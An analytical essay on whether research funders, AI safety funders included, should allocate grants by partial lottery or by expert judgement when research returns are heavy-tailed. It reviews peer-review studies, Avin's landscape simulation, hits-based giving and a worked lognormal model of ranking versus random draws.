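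The top band is about the size of the pool that Fang and Casadevall wanted to draw from, but NIH did not propose a draw. Its staff would choose from the bands, weighing the reviewers' comments against the agency's priorities, its budget and the projects it already funds. So someone can accept that panels can't rank good proposals and still reject a lottery, leaving the decision to other people instead. This is an improvement if the staff know something useful that the panel doesn't. If they don't, the plan replaces one unreliable choice with another and lacks the openness of a draw.

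### Time taken from research

The Australian applicants put a median of 22 working days into each proposal, according to an estimate based on only 42 researchers at two institutes. Graves and colleagues estimated that the whole round cost A$47.9 million, of which applicants bore 85%, reviewers 9% and the council's administration 5%. In a larger survey described by Avin, Herbert and colleagues (2013) questioned 285 scientists who had applied to the same council in 2012. A new proposal took them 38 days on average and a resubmission 28. Across the round, applicants spent about 550 working years on proposals, and their salaries for that time equalled 14% of the council's funding budget. Spending more days on a proposal did not noticeably improve its chances.

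In comparison, the direct cost of reviewing is small. According to Fang and Casadevall, NIH's review centre spent $110 million a year to assess about 75,000 applications. That is under $1,500 per application and less than half a percent of the agency's budget, which was roughly $30 billion at the time. The pressure on reviewers has grown since then. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* reports more than 35,000 applications under review for the January 2027 funding round. To cope, most panels will discuss only 30–35% of their applications instead of the usual half.

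On these figures, most lotteries can save only a limited amount. If applicants still write full proposals and reviewers still read them, a draw at the end affects only part of the 15% that falls on reviewers and the funder. Supporters who rely on the cost argument therefore need a lottery that also changes what applicants have to do.

A partial lottery could let funders ask applicants for less. The Australian proposals were 70 to 120 pages long, and the research plan took up only nine of those pages. A reviewer who only has to decide whether a project is good enough to enter the draw may need little more than the plan. But a funder could shorten its forms without drawing lots, and Graves and colleagues recommended trying that too.

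A lottery can also reduce the incentive to polish proposals. In a ranked contest, any improvement might lift a proposal over the funding line, so all applicants have a reason to keep working even if the ranking hardly changes. In a partial lottery, further work doesn't improve a proposal's chances once it is good enough to enter the draw. Gross and Bergstrom (2019) defend partial lotteries on similar economic grounds. *Should we fund research randomly?* (Bedessem, 2019) summarises their argument as being that, when grants are scarce, the work spent on proposals that are never funded wastes a significant part of what the grants achieve. The drawback of a lottery is that some of the lost effort would have improved the research plan. How much depends on whether applicants spend their last week on the design of the experiment or on the wording.

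Fang and Casadevall's rule on re-entry saves time more directly, because a proposal that has passed doesn't need to be written again. The rule suits work that keeps its value for a year or two. In AI safety, where a new model can make a planned experiment pointless within months, a funder would probably have to recheck old proposals before each draw.

### The work that reviewers mark down

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Avin compares them to rulers. If rulers give different lengths for the same stick, something is wrong with them, but if they all have the same error, they will all give the same wrong length. Supporters of lotteries think that reviewers share an error of this kind about unusual work. Adding reviewers would not correct it, because averaging reduces random error but not shared bias.

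Boudreau and colleagues (2016) found some direct evidence of the bias. They measured the novelty of research proposals by comparing keywords assigned by an independent librarian with those in the existing literature. Reviewers' scores were highest when about half of a proposal's keywords were new and fell steeply once more than 70% were. Avin notes that unfamiliarity seemed to lower the scores without making them more scattered, as one would expect from a bias. Scarce money probably makes reviewers more cautious. Fang and Casadevall quote the Nobel laureate Roger Kornberg, who complained in 2007 that work which "isn't virtually certain of success" does not get funded.

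Reviewers may be right to score novel projects lower, because many strange ideas are strange for good reason. The philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi defended this caution in 1962. He argued that a project's merit depends on its scientific value, plausibility and originality, and that the more original a project is, the harder it is to judge its plausibility. Polanyi accepted that peer review would occasionally reject a good original project in order to keep out cranks. The philosopher Donald Gillies replies that this loss is too great. An implausible project that fails wastes one grant, but rejecting a breakthrough may lose far more than all the failures together.

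Gillies's reply brings heavy tails into the case for lotteries. It requires breakthroughs to be enormously valuable, and also common enough among the proposals reviewers mark down that choosing randomly among those proposals is worthwhile on average. Suppose a breakthrough is worth 100 ordinary successes. If one unusual proposal in 50 leads to a breakthrough, an unusual proposal is worth two ordinary successes on average, and reviewers should favour it. If the rate is one in 500, it is worth a fifth of an ordinary success, and reviewers were right to mark it down.

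### Avin's landscape

In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin used a computer model to test whether a bias against unfamiliar work could make a lottery better than peer review. The model represents a field of research as a landscape on a square grid. Each point is a possible project, nearby points are similar projects, and the height of a point is the value of the project's result. The model places hills of random height and width at random locations. A 100-by-100 landscape has 10,000 possible projects, 100 hills and 50 funded scientists.

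Each scientist works on one project for two to seven years. When it ends, its height is added to the field's total, and the scientist proposes to move to the highest neighbouring point. The scientist then competes for a new grant against newcomers who start at random points, and about one candidate in five wins.

At first the funder can see none of the landscape. Each project someone undertakes reveals the area within two steps of it, so the visible area represents what a community can judge from its past work. Avin compares five funding rules.

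| Rule | Candidates it funds | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Those on the highest ground anywhere | Perfect knowledge, as a benchmark |
| Best visible | Those on the highest ground within the field of vision, and nobody outside it | Peer review |
| Lottery | A random selection of all candidates | A full lottery |
| Old boys | Everyone who already has a grant, with no newcomers | No competition |
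| Triage | Half by "best visible", half by a draw among candidates outside the field of vision | Review for familiar work and chance for the rest |

The landscape also changes as scientists explore it. A finished project drops to zero, because nobody can discover the same thing twice. A major discovery lowers the ground around it, since similar work is no longer as new, and raises a new hill somewhere else at random. In this setting, peer review keeps sending scientists to ground that earlier grants have made visible and partly used up. New hills mostly appear in areas that are not yet visible, where peer review funds no one. The lottery sometimes funds a newcomer there, and any later grant to that person lets them climb.

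Over 50 simulated years, the lottery and triage accumulated more value than peer review on large landscapes (about 100 by 100 and above). With all three kinds of change, they did about as well as the rule based on perfect knowledge of current heights. Peer review also lost most of its advantage in consistency, since its grants varied in value almost as much as those awarded by lot. On small landscapes the choice of rule mattered much less. Avin suggests that a topic as broad as the search for new cancer therapies has more than 10,000 possible projects. AI safety as a whole may be that broad, but a call for work on a single technique probably is not.

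The lottery does better because it funds exploration in a field where familiar areas lose value and new opportunities arise unseen. This reason to fund unusual work does not depend on heavy-tailed returns, and would hold even if no project were worth a hundred others.

The model's support for real lotteries is less clear. The alternatives to the lottery are all short-sighted. Under "best visible", the funder picks the most valuable projects it can see today and ignores what a grant would reveal about unfamiliar areas, while under "old boys" it never funds anyone new. A funder could instead explore deliberately, for example by reserving money for proposals far from anything it has funded before and choosing the most promising of them. Triage already requires the funder to judge which proposals are unfamiliar. Avin did not test a rule for deliberate exploration, so the model shows that some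 exploration is better than none, but not that chance is the best way to explore.

The ranking of the rules also depends on how far reviewers can see. Avin varied this distance on a 150 by 150 landscape. The lottery beat peer review when reviewers could see two or three steps, but not when they could see further. Triage stayed ahead of peer review up to four or five steps. Avin chose two steps partly because of Boudreau's finding, reasoning that a proposal three steps away would have so many new keywords that a panel would reject it. Most such models have less support than this, but converting keyword overlap into distance on a grid requires several assumptions. Real reviewers also don't go from perfect sight to complete blindness at a fixed distance, as Avin acknowledges.

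The landscape also has only two dimensions, while real projects differ in methods, data, theory, staff and much else. On a flat grid, a scientist has only eight neighbouring projects and easily gets stuck on a small hill. More dimensions would add ways up, which would help a funder that backs familiar work, but they would also add much more unseen ground, which would help the lottery. Nobody can tell from the two-dimensional version which effect is stronger.

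Two other simplifications in the model matter for AI safety. All the scientists in it are equally able, so the funder gains nothing by judging people, and none of the projects does harm. Avin warns against basing policy directly on a single idealised model.

Bedessem questions the idea that reviewers can't judge unfamiliar work. Scientific projects share techniques, instruments and questions with many others, so reviewers can judge a new project by what it would contribute to those others. When George Beadle and Edward Tatum studied how genes relate to enzymes in a bread mould, they chose nutrients that also interested food companies and agricultural researchers, so people in several fields had reason to want the results even though the experiment was original. Bedessem thinks that isolated projects are rarer than supporters of lotteries assume. This is a good argument that reviewers could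 recognise valuable novelty, but Boudreau's scores suggest that they often don't reward it.

The most practical difficulty with a partial lottery is that reviewers still decide which proposals enter the draw. If they mark down unusual proposals, many of these will be left out, and the winners will be drawn mostly from conventional ones. Fang and Casadevall's pool, the top 20–30%, could exclude the very work that gives Avin's lottery its advantage. A funder that accepts the argument from breakthroughs should therefore set a low bar for the pool, screen only for competence and possible harm, or use triage, with a separate draw for proposals that reviewers find hard to place. A funder worried only about disagreement among reviewers could limit the draw to proposals near the funding line.

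### Fairness

Some reasons for drawing lots don't depend on how returns are distributed. Fang and Casadevall consider fairness, not saved money, the main benefit of their scheme. They cite an analysis in which women were about 7% less likely than men to win grants, and another in which Black applicants to NIH did worse than others with similar training and publications. A draw treats everyone in the pool alike, but it can't help applicants a biased panel has already kept out.

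Avin discusses a related principle from Boyle (1998), who argued that a selection process should not separate people when the measured difference between them could easily be an error. Under his scheme for the exam that once decided entry to British grammar schools, the top 5% would have received places automatically, the bottom 55% would have received none, and a weighted lottery would have decided among the other 40%. Applicants may also find losing a draw less painful than being told they weren't good enough, and reviewers no longer have to defend distinctions they don't believe in.

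The fairness argument for lotteries is strongest for a public agency that controls much of a field's money and answers to taxpayers. A private AI safety funder whose donors want the greatest possible reduction in risk has less reason to give up expected value for fairness. It may still want to avoid bias, because a panel that overlooks good researchers loses the work they would have done.

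## The case for choosing by judgement

A funder can accept that outcomes are very unequal and that panels are unreliable, and still conclude that it should choose more carefully. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, has argued for this since 2016 under the name hits-based giving. Its case depends on the claim that a well-informed person can tell beforehand which risky projects are the better bets. Many supporters of lotteries dispute this claim.

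### Looking harder for the hits

Holden Karnofsky set out the approach at a time when he and Cari Tuna approved every grant at what was then Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky calls venture capital a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes pay for many failures, and he suspected that the best philanthropy works the same way. He valued a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths as highly as one with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The funder was therefore open to projects that were more than 90% likely to fail.

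Karnofsky's evidence is partly historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which may have saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. A funder with one such success and many failures would still have done very well. Karnofsky acknowledges that such stories may leave out the failures. But even a complete record would show only that a few grants matter enormously, not that anyone could have identified them in advance.

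Besides heavy-tailed returns, Karnofsky's case for choosing by judgement relies on the belief that some high-risk projects "are much more promising than others". He advises funders to learn a field deeply, back strong leaders with few conditions, and let the best-informed person decide. This advice is meant to improve the odds of finding a hit, though he doesn't claim that anyone can spot one reliably.

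This last piece of advice comes from a complaint that Karnofsky shares with supporters of lotteries, that a compromise among many people with different views will usually be defensible but seldom extraordinary. If panels mark down unusual work, a funder can give one person discretion instead of drawing lots. At ARPA-E, a US agency for energy research, programme directors choose projects without a panel. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, describes a study by Goldstein and Kearney, which found that the directors favoured proposals that divided reviewers or that reviewers called creative, with no significant loss in the projects' short-term performance. But the study didn't compare the directors with a lottery, and a measure of short-term performance would miss most breakthroughs.

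Discretion also makes it easier to favour friends. Karnofsky lived with friends from the effective altruism movement, and many of his staff had similar ties. He refused to bar friends from giving advice or applying for grants, because the best few projects might account for most of the funder's impact and some of them might come from friends. He therefore accepted conflicts of interest because of heavy-tailed returns, whereas a draw would remove those conflicts for the proposals in the pool.

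Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the funder's current statement, keeps most of this and adds some caution. The funder suspects that its estimates are more often too high than too low, so it sometimes prefers a safer grant to a riskier one with a higher estimated value. Its staff also forecast the odds that a grant will succeed and track those forecasts. The hits it lists include its support from 2017 for David Baker, who used machine learning to design proteins and won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Its disappointments include work on gene drives against malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives. The funder finds that past performance predicts future results, and Baker was already a leader in his field. But the statement gives neither a hit rate nor the accuracy of the forecasts, and without them nobody can tell how much better the funder's judgement is than a draw.

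### What grantmakers do besides scoring

Luke Muehlhauser leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance team. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), he says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work he would like to see, such as technology for verifying AI treaties or better systems for reporting AI incidents. His team therefore does "active grantmaking", in which it designs a project, searches for a founder and persuades that person to take the money, which a lottery could not do.

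Grantmakers also change the proposals they receive. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel (2025) recalls that the researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 to pay for computing in one experiment. Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger, and the request became a $1 million grant to Gross and Rajashree Agrawal. They later founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematically proving software correct, and doubt they would have aimed so high otherwise. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) lists smaller changes, such as moving money between parts of a project or making the second half of a grant depend on milestones.

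A reviewer who read only the written plan would also miss anything the applicant left out. According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers talk to former colleagues and neutral experts because applicants have reason to present themselves favourably. In one composite of real cases, an applicant's last project fell apart because they screamed at their subordinates, but they have since had anger-management training and seem to get along with their current team. Grantmakers also try to find out whether other funders have already turned a proposal down for good reasons.

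A funder that used a lottery could still do some of this work, such as checking references during screening and helping the winners improve their plans. Only the work that helps it choose among fundable proposals adds to *R* − *D*, the gain from further review, and grantmakers rarely separate that part from the rest when they describe their successes. Gross might have benefited just as much from Mendel's advice if a draw had selected him. The two can't be fully separated, though, because grantmakers have to decide whom to spend time on.

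Grantmakers' time is scarce. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient Giving reject or delay proposals that were plausibly good enough, because nobody had time to assess them properly. Muehlhauser (2026) writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the funder had to close an open call to do more active grantmaking. In the comments, the blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and another reader asked why the funder didn't investigate less rigorously instead of hiring more staff. Muehlhauser replied to Alexander that an organisation may be able to use more money well and still fall below the funder's bar. A third reader thought that a past grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight. If so, careful choice failed to prevent a serious mistake. If judgement is most valuable in finding founders, a funder short of staff might do best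 to draw lots among adequate applications and use the time saved for active grantmaking.

Judgement can also guide exploration. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes how a lead investigator writes up each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other fund managers add their scores, and the application succeeds if the average is above a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. The managers give credit for what a grant could teach them. They were the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, partly to learn whether such videos could work, and they have kept funding him since. Unlike the lottery in Avin's model, which explored by chance, the managers picked a project they already thought promising.

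### An overrated favourite is still the favourite

Smith and Winkler (2006) proved that, on average, the option with the highest estimate turns out worse than its estimate. Critics of ranking can cite this result, which is known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates of their value are unbiased with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate will average 0.85, so anyone who trusts it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The disappointment comes from the selection, since an option is more likely to come first if its error is positive.

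But the other two options are also worth zero, so drawing lots would do no better. When the options really differ, the curse shrinks the top-scoring option's advantage without reversing it. Suppose the average proposal deserves 5 points out of 10, half the variation in scores is error, and quality and error both follow a bell curve. The best guess for any proposal is then halfway between its score and 5, so proposals that scored 9, 8 and 7 are probably worth about 7, 6.5 and 6. The top proposal's estimate is two points below its score, but it is still expected to be worth half a point more than a random pick from the three. A funder should correct for the curse when deciding whether a project clears a fixed bar, but the correction doesn't change which proposal ranks first.

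Judgement can be better than a draw even when a panel has little chance of finding the best project. Thorngate and Carroll (1987) showed that the best contestant may rarely win a contest with noisy judging. But if the top-ranked of 100 proposals has only a 5% chance of being the best, that is still five times the chance of a random pick.

A lottery can also look good because it is compared with a bad alternative. Pluchino and colleagues (2010) modelled a company in which random promotions worked better than promoting the best performers. They assumed that people's performance in one job has no bearing on how well they do in the next, so each promotion replaced a known performance with a random one. Promoting the worst performers therefore worked best of all, because they had the most room to improve and the best performers stayed in jobs they did well. In a follow-up study, Pluchino and colleagues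 left out this strategy and compared random promotion with promoting the best.

### When a draw can win

A ranking can do worse than a random draw when some scores are noisier than others, because the noisiest scores are the most likely to be extreme. Suppose 99 projects have a true value of zero and one has a true value of 0.1, and the errors in the 99 estimates tend to be 10% larger than the error in the other. In simulations, the best project ranks first only 0.7% of the time, while a random draw would pick it 1% of the time.

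Success can also be a misleading sign of ability when it makes further success more likely. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) summarises a model by Denrell and Liu in which the most extreme successes tend to come from settings where early luck compounds, so the very top performers can be less able than those just below them. In an older model, by March, competition has already removed the weak, and expected ability levels off above a certain level of performance. A draw from the fundable pool would then do almost as well as choosing by score, because the proposals in it would be about equally good. Where high scores do mislead, a funder that knows which ones to distrust can discount them and do better than a draw, but a funder that doesn't know may be better off drawing lots.

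Lotteries can also do better than judgement when one grant affects the value of later ones, as in Avin's model. To explore better than a lottery does, a funder would have to estimate how much it would learn from each grant. This may be too difficult in practice, particularly if the funder doesn't know what other funders will do, results take years to appear, or experts disagree about how to judge them.

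AI safety has some of that disagreement. One reader of Mendel's post argued that most of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers lack the technical understanding to recognise work on the hardest problems. But the reader proposed regranting by researchers who have that understanding, which would add variety without using chance. Funders can often also get a lottery's other benefits without running one. Open Philanthropy once spared applicants almost all the work of applying by considering applications they had already written for another programme.

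### A formula tested on 4,400 researchers

Sinatra and colleagues (2016) studied the careers of 2,887 physicists and found lasting differences between scientists in how well cited their work tends to be. Supporters of lotteries sometimes cite the same study, which also found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in their sequence of papers. But the timing of a hit may be random even if some people are much more likely to have one.

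In *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026) asked how a funder should use such differences. They collected the publication records of about 4,400 researchers at 20 institutions over two consecutive five-year periods. For each period, they ranked researchers within their institution by number of papers, citations per paper and citations of their most-cited paper, then averaged the three percentiles to give each researcher a score between 0 and 1. Scores in the first period predicted scores in the second, although results varied widely and exceptional papers were hard to foresee.

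Sorzano and Pueche-Granados then searched for the best way to divide a budget on the basis of first-period scores. They measured success by

*U* = Σ *b*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

where *b*ᵢ is researcher *i*'s share of the budget and *s*ᵢ is that researcher's score in the second period. One set of rules gave more money to higher scorers and could reserve part of the budget to spread more widely. The best of these rules reserved nothing and concentrated the money as steeply as the tested range allowed. Another set drew winners by lot, with better odds for higher scores. The best of these had only five winners and gave no weight to exploration.

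The lottery that they recommend comes from a different objective, which includes a penalty for departing from equal odds. The expected score minus this penalty is highest under a softmax rule, which turns scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*c* · *s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*c* · *s*ⱼ), with *c* = (1 − *α*)/(*ατ*)

Here *p*ᵢ is researcher *i*'s chance in a single draw, *α* is the weight on exploration, and *τ* sets the strength of the penalty. The chance is now based on a predicted score. When *c* is near zero, everyone has almost the same chance, and as *c* grows, the odds concentrate on the top scorers. With *c* = 5, a researcher with a score of 0.9 has about seven times the chance of one with 0.5. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados say explicitly that they added exploration as a policy aim because maximising *U* did not produce it.

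The result is weaker evidence for concentration than it seems, because *U* has no diminishing returns. A researcher's millionth dollar counts as much as the first, so *U* is highest when the researcher with the best expected score gets everything. If two researchers have expected scores of 0.99 and 0.98, maximizing *U* gives the whole budget to the first. If the value of a grant instead rose with the square root of its size, the best split would be 50.5% to the first and 49.5% to the second. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados left diminishing returns out of *U*, although they discuss a review by Aagaard and colleagues (2020) that found evidence of them beyond a certain level of funding.

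Their use of percentiles also removes the heavy tail. A researcher with 10,000 citations may rank just one place above another with 1,000 and get almost the same score. Since the average score is about 0.5 and the maximum is 1, no rule can do more than about twice as well on *U* as a full lottery. With raw citations, the gain from choosing well might be far larger, or it might depend on a few people whose success nobody could have predicted. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados attribute the concentration partly to heavy-tailed returns, but *U* cannot measure how much those returns matter.

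The study does support the more modest conclusion that past records contain some information about future work. Using them doesn't require anyone to write or review a proposal, so a funder that wants a lottery because review is expensive could weight the odds by track record with little extra work. This would help less with newcomers, who matter a great deal to small AI safety funds. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados excluded anyone with fewer than two papers in the first period.

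### Feedback, incentives and legitimacy

A funder that makes forecasts about its grants can check them later and learn where its judgement fails. If it draws lots without forming a view of each proposal, it loses this feedback and has little advice to give the losers. Barnett (2016), in *Funding by Lottery*, replies that a lottery provides different feedback because it works as a randomised trial. Winners and losers from the same pool are equally good on average, so later differences between them show the effect of the money. A funder that supports only its favourites can't easily separate the effect of a grant from the quality of the person who received it. But Barnett, who was following applicants to New Zealand's lottery, thought that clear results might take at least a decade because the numbers were small. A funder could also record forecasts for the whole pool before the draw and check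 them later, although this would use up some of the time that the lottery saves.

Applicants may also put less care into proposals that only need to qualify for a draw. Gross and Bergstrom, in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, regard much of that care as waste. In their model, a lottery's efficiency depends on the share of proposals that qualify, not the share that wins. A lottery for which 45% qualify is as efficient as an ordinary competition that funds 45%, even if the lottery has money for far fewer. A funder that wants to keep some reward for excellence can use several tiers, with better odds for better proposals. Both the scientific value and the waste then fall between those of an ordinary competition and a single-tier lottery.

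Funders also worry about how a lottery would look. When Barnett discussed the idea with Australian agencies, one staff member objected, "It would make it look like we don't know what we're doing." Barnett replies that scientists have repeatedly tried and failed to rank proposals accurately, and that funders should explain this to politicians and the public. Applicants may need less persuading. Wang cites a survey in which applicants to New Zealand's scheme favoured the lottery by about two to one, though people who apply to such a scheme may be unusually favourable to lotteries. Wang also cites a survey in which scientists rejected a pure lottery but accepted a draw after peer review.

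A private funder must also keep its donors' trust. Hazell thinks donors give more when skilled grantmakers are available to find and vet projects, so a lottery could shrink the budget if donors saw it as a lack of judgement. But Karnofsky argued that a hits-based funder must be willing to look overconfident and underinformed. A funder that accepts this risk to fund an unusual project can hardly reject a lottery just because it would look bad.

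## What heavy tails imply for a draw, worked through

In the earlier example of 100 projects, reviewers could foresee nothing, everything or a shortlist of ten. Real reviewers probably have a little foresight about every proposal. A simple model can show how much that helps when some projects matter far more than others. Its results are only illustrative, because they depend mainly on how unequal projects are and how well scores track value, and nobody knows either for AI safety grants.

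### The model

Suppose that the value *V* of a project is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This shape arises when many independent factors multiply, such as the skill of the team, the importance of the question and the number of people who use the answer. In symbols,

ln *V* = *μ* + *σZ*

where *Z* is a standard normal variable, *μ* sets the value of a typical project and *σ* is the spread. When *σ* is 0.5, the best 1% of projects produce about 3% of the total value. When *σ* is 2, they produce 37%, and the average project is worth 7.4 times the median one.

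Reviewers give each proposal a score *S*, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *S* and *Z* are jointly normal with correlation *ρ*, which measures predictive validity. If *ρ* is 0.3, the better of two randomly chosen proposals gets the higher score 60% of the time. If *ρ* is 0.1, this happens 53% of the time.

Among proposals with score *s*, *Z* has mean *ρs* and variance 1 − *ρ*². The standard formula for the mean of a lognormal variable then gives

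E[*V* | *S* = *s*] = E[*V*] · exp(*ρσs* − *ρ*²*σ*²/2)

The funder supports the top fraction *q* of proposals, which are those with scores above a cut-off *z*. To find their average value, multiply this expression by the normal density *φ*(*s*), add it up over all scores above *z*, and divide by *q*. The exponential only shifts the bell curve, because exp(*ρσs* − *ρ*²*σ*²/2) · *φ*(*s*) = *φ*(*s* − *ρσ*). The result is

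average value of funded projects ÷ average value of all projects = Φ(*ρσ* − *z*)/*q*

where Φ is the normal distribution function. A full lottery scores exactly 1 on this measure, so the ratio is the gain from ranking.

### Heavier tails make ranking more valuable

Suppose that 100 eligible proposals compete for 20 grants of equal size. Then *q* is 0.2 and *z* is 0.84.

| Spread *σ* | Share of value from the best 1% | Gain at *ρ* = 0.1 | Gain at *ρ* = 0.3 | Gain at *ρ* = 0.5 | Gain with perfect foresight |
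|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 9% | 1.15 | 1.47 | 1.83 | 2.81 |
| 2 | 37% | 1.30 | 2.02 | 2.81 | 4.38 |

In every column, the gain rises with the spread. Reviewers with a *ρ* of 0.3 add 22% to the value of a full lottery when projects are fairly equal and double it when projects are very unequal. Even reviewers with a *ρ* of 0.1 add 30% in the most unequal case.

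The gain depends only on the product of *ρ* and *σ*, so heavier tails increase it unless foresight worsens by at least the same factor. If *σ* rises from 0.5 to 2, *ρ* has to fall from 0.3 to 0.075 to keep the gain at 1.22. Someone who argues for a lottery because of heavy tails therefore needs a separate reason to think that foresight gets much worse as outcomes become more unequal. There may be one, since the biggest successes sometimes depend on events, such as a pandemic, that no reviewer could have foreseen.

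Holding *ρ* constant is already a fairly pessimistic assumption about reviewers. Suppose that a reviewer's estimate is the true value multiplied by an independent lognormal error with spread *τ*. Then

*ρ* = *σ*/√(*σ*² + *τ*²)

and *ρ* stays at 0.3 only if *τ* grows in proportion to *σ*, in this case from 1.6 to 6.4. If *τ* stayed at 1.6 while *σ* rose to 2, *ρ* would climb to 0.78 and the gain to 3.8.

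Heavy tails also weaken the correlation between scores and value, even when the scores are useful. If scores have a correlation of *ρ* with the logarithm of value, their correlation with value itself is *ρσ*/√(exp(*σ*²) − 1). With *ρ* at 0.3 and *σ* at 2, this is only 0.08, although choosing by those scores doubles the value of the grants. Someone who compares review scores with raw citation counts could easily find almost no correlation and wrongly conclude that a draw would do as well.

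### Ranking compared with a draw from the top 40%

Most funders who consider lotteries would screen first, so the more useful comparison is with a partial lottery. Suppose reviewers identify the top 40 of the 100 proposals and a draw picks 20 of them. The winners' average value is then that of the top 40%, which the same formula gives with *q* = 0.4 and *z* = 0.25. The table assumes a spread of 2.

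| | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a full ranking | 2.02 | 1.30 |
| Gain from a draw among the top 40% | 1.59 | 1.20 |
| Chance that a full ranking funds the best of the 100 projects | about 46% | about 28% |
| Chance that the draw funds it | about 35% | about 25% |
| Most that the extra review may cost, as a share of the grant budget | 29% | 9% |
| Most value that delay may destroy | 21% | 8% |

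A funder can pay for the extra review by making fewer grants, dropping the lowest-ranked winners first. At a *ρ* of 0.3, the top 14 proposals are worth about as much as 20 drawn from the top 40. Ranking is therefore better than a draw unless the extra review costs more than about six of the 20 grants. At a *ρ* of 0.1, the limit is about two grants. If the grants are $100,000 each and only the 40 proposals in the pool need the extra review, the limits are about $15,000 and $4,500 per proposal. Both are well above the $1,500 or so that the US National Institutes of Health once spent on reviewing an application. For grants of $10,000, the limits fall to $1,500 and $450, and $450 may not cover a day of an expert's time.

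Even when review is free, the delay it causes can make a draw the better choice. At a *ρ* of 0.1, the draw does better if waiting for the ranking destroys more than 8% of the value of the chosen projects. Losing two of the 20 teams to other jobs would typically be enough.

All these limits apply to review beyond what it takes to find the top 40. If that first sorting already produced scores, the funder can rank by them at no extra cost, which is Goldberg and colleagues' objection to drawing lots. Suppose a quick check has a *ρ* of 0.1 and a full review has a *ρ* of 0.3. Ranking by the quick check gives a gain of 1.30, more than the 1.20 from a draw among its top 40%. Compared with the quick ranking, the full review would then be worth up to 46% of the grant budget. A funder that wants to save on review should therefore consider ranking on less information before considering a draw.

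Economic theory supports the same general conclusion under different assumptions. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, describe a model by Ben-Porath and colleagues in which applicants know their own merit and the funder can verify any claim at a cost. In the best procedure, the funder sets a merit threshold. If anyone claims to exceed it, the funder checks the highest claim and funds that applicant if the claim is true. If nobody does, the funder draws lots without checking anyone. The threshold rises, and draws become more common, when checking costs more or when applicants are more alike. Heavy tails make applicants less alike, which favours checking. The assumption that applicants know their own merit is the model's weak point, because researchers often don't know which of their projects will matter.

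They also describe a model by Condorelli in which the funder wants grants to go where they are most valuable but counts the effort applicants spend competing as a loss. The best way to allocate the grants depends on the hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that an applicant's value is just above some level, given that it is at least that high. If the hazard rate never falls as the level rises, as with thin tails, a plain draw is best, because the leading applicants are close in value and would use up most of the gain from competition in trying to outdo one another. If it always falls, as with the heaviest tails, a competition that requires effort is best.

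The hazard rate of a lognormal variable first rises and then falls, so Condorelli's rule combines a draw for lower values with a ranking for higher ones. The rule puts practically everyone in the draw when *σ* is 0.5, but ranks all but about the bottom 7% when *σ* is 2. In this case, heavy tails are a clear argument against a lottery, even for a funder that cares about applicants' time.

A draw can also change who applies. In a model by Adda and Ottaviani, which Carnehl and colleagues explain in detail, noisier selection makes success depend less on merit, so more weak applicants apply and the average quality of applications falls. The comparison above leaves out this drawback because it uses the same 100 proposals whatever the procedure.

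In Adda and Ottaviani's model, if merit has a heavier tail than an exponential distribution, a larger budget attracts proportionally even more applications, so the success rate falls. This happened in the US after the 2009 stimulus. A funder in a fast-growing field would then have more to read for each grant, but would also gain more from ranking. If only 10 of the 100 proposals could win, the gain from ranking at a *ρ* of 0.3 would rise from 2.02 to 2.48, while a draw among the top 40% would still give 1.59.

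### Scores that stop helping or mislead

The model assumes that scores are equally informative at every level. If reviewers could identify the top 40% but their scores meant nothing within that group, ranking would also give 1.59, and any money spent on it would be wasted. Many supporters of lotteries claim that scores are uninformative within the top group.

A weak correlation within the pool does not prove that scores are uninformative there. The pool contains only the top 40% of proposals, and narrowing the range of scores lowers the correlation. If *ρ* is 0.3 among all proposals, it is only about 0.17 within the pool, yet that is enough to produce the whole difference between 1.59 and 2.02. Wang found that scores remained informative even among papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected. Papers chosen by average score later ranked almost seven percentile points higher in citations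 than a random selection. Finished papers are easier to judge than plans, though, so scores may be less informative for proposals.

Ranking can do worse than a draw if reviewers mark down projects with uncertain outcomes. *Our grantmaking process* gives the example of a niche policy proposal that may be ignored but could influence a national government. Suppose 20 of the 100 proposals are like this, with a *σ* of 2, and the other 80 are conventional, with a *σ* of 1. Both kinds have a median value of 1, but the unusual projects are worth 7.4 on average and the conventional ones 1.6. If reviewers reject all the unusual projects and rank the rest with a *ρ* of 0.3, the results are as follows.

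| Procedure | Average value per grant |
|---|---|
| Draw among the top 40 conventional proposals | 2.04 |
| Ranking of the conventional proposals | 2.33 |
| Full lottery among all 100 | 2.80 |
| All 20 grants to the unusual proposals | 7.39 |

The full lottery beats the biased ranking, but a partial lottery after biased screening does worst. A funder that recognises the bias can do far better than any draw by favouring unusual work. These results depend on the typical unusual project being worth as much as the typical conventional one. If it is worth less than about a fifth as much, conventional projects are worth more on average, and the reviewers were right to prefer them.

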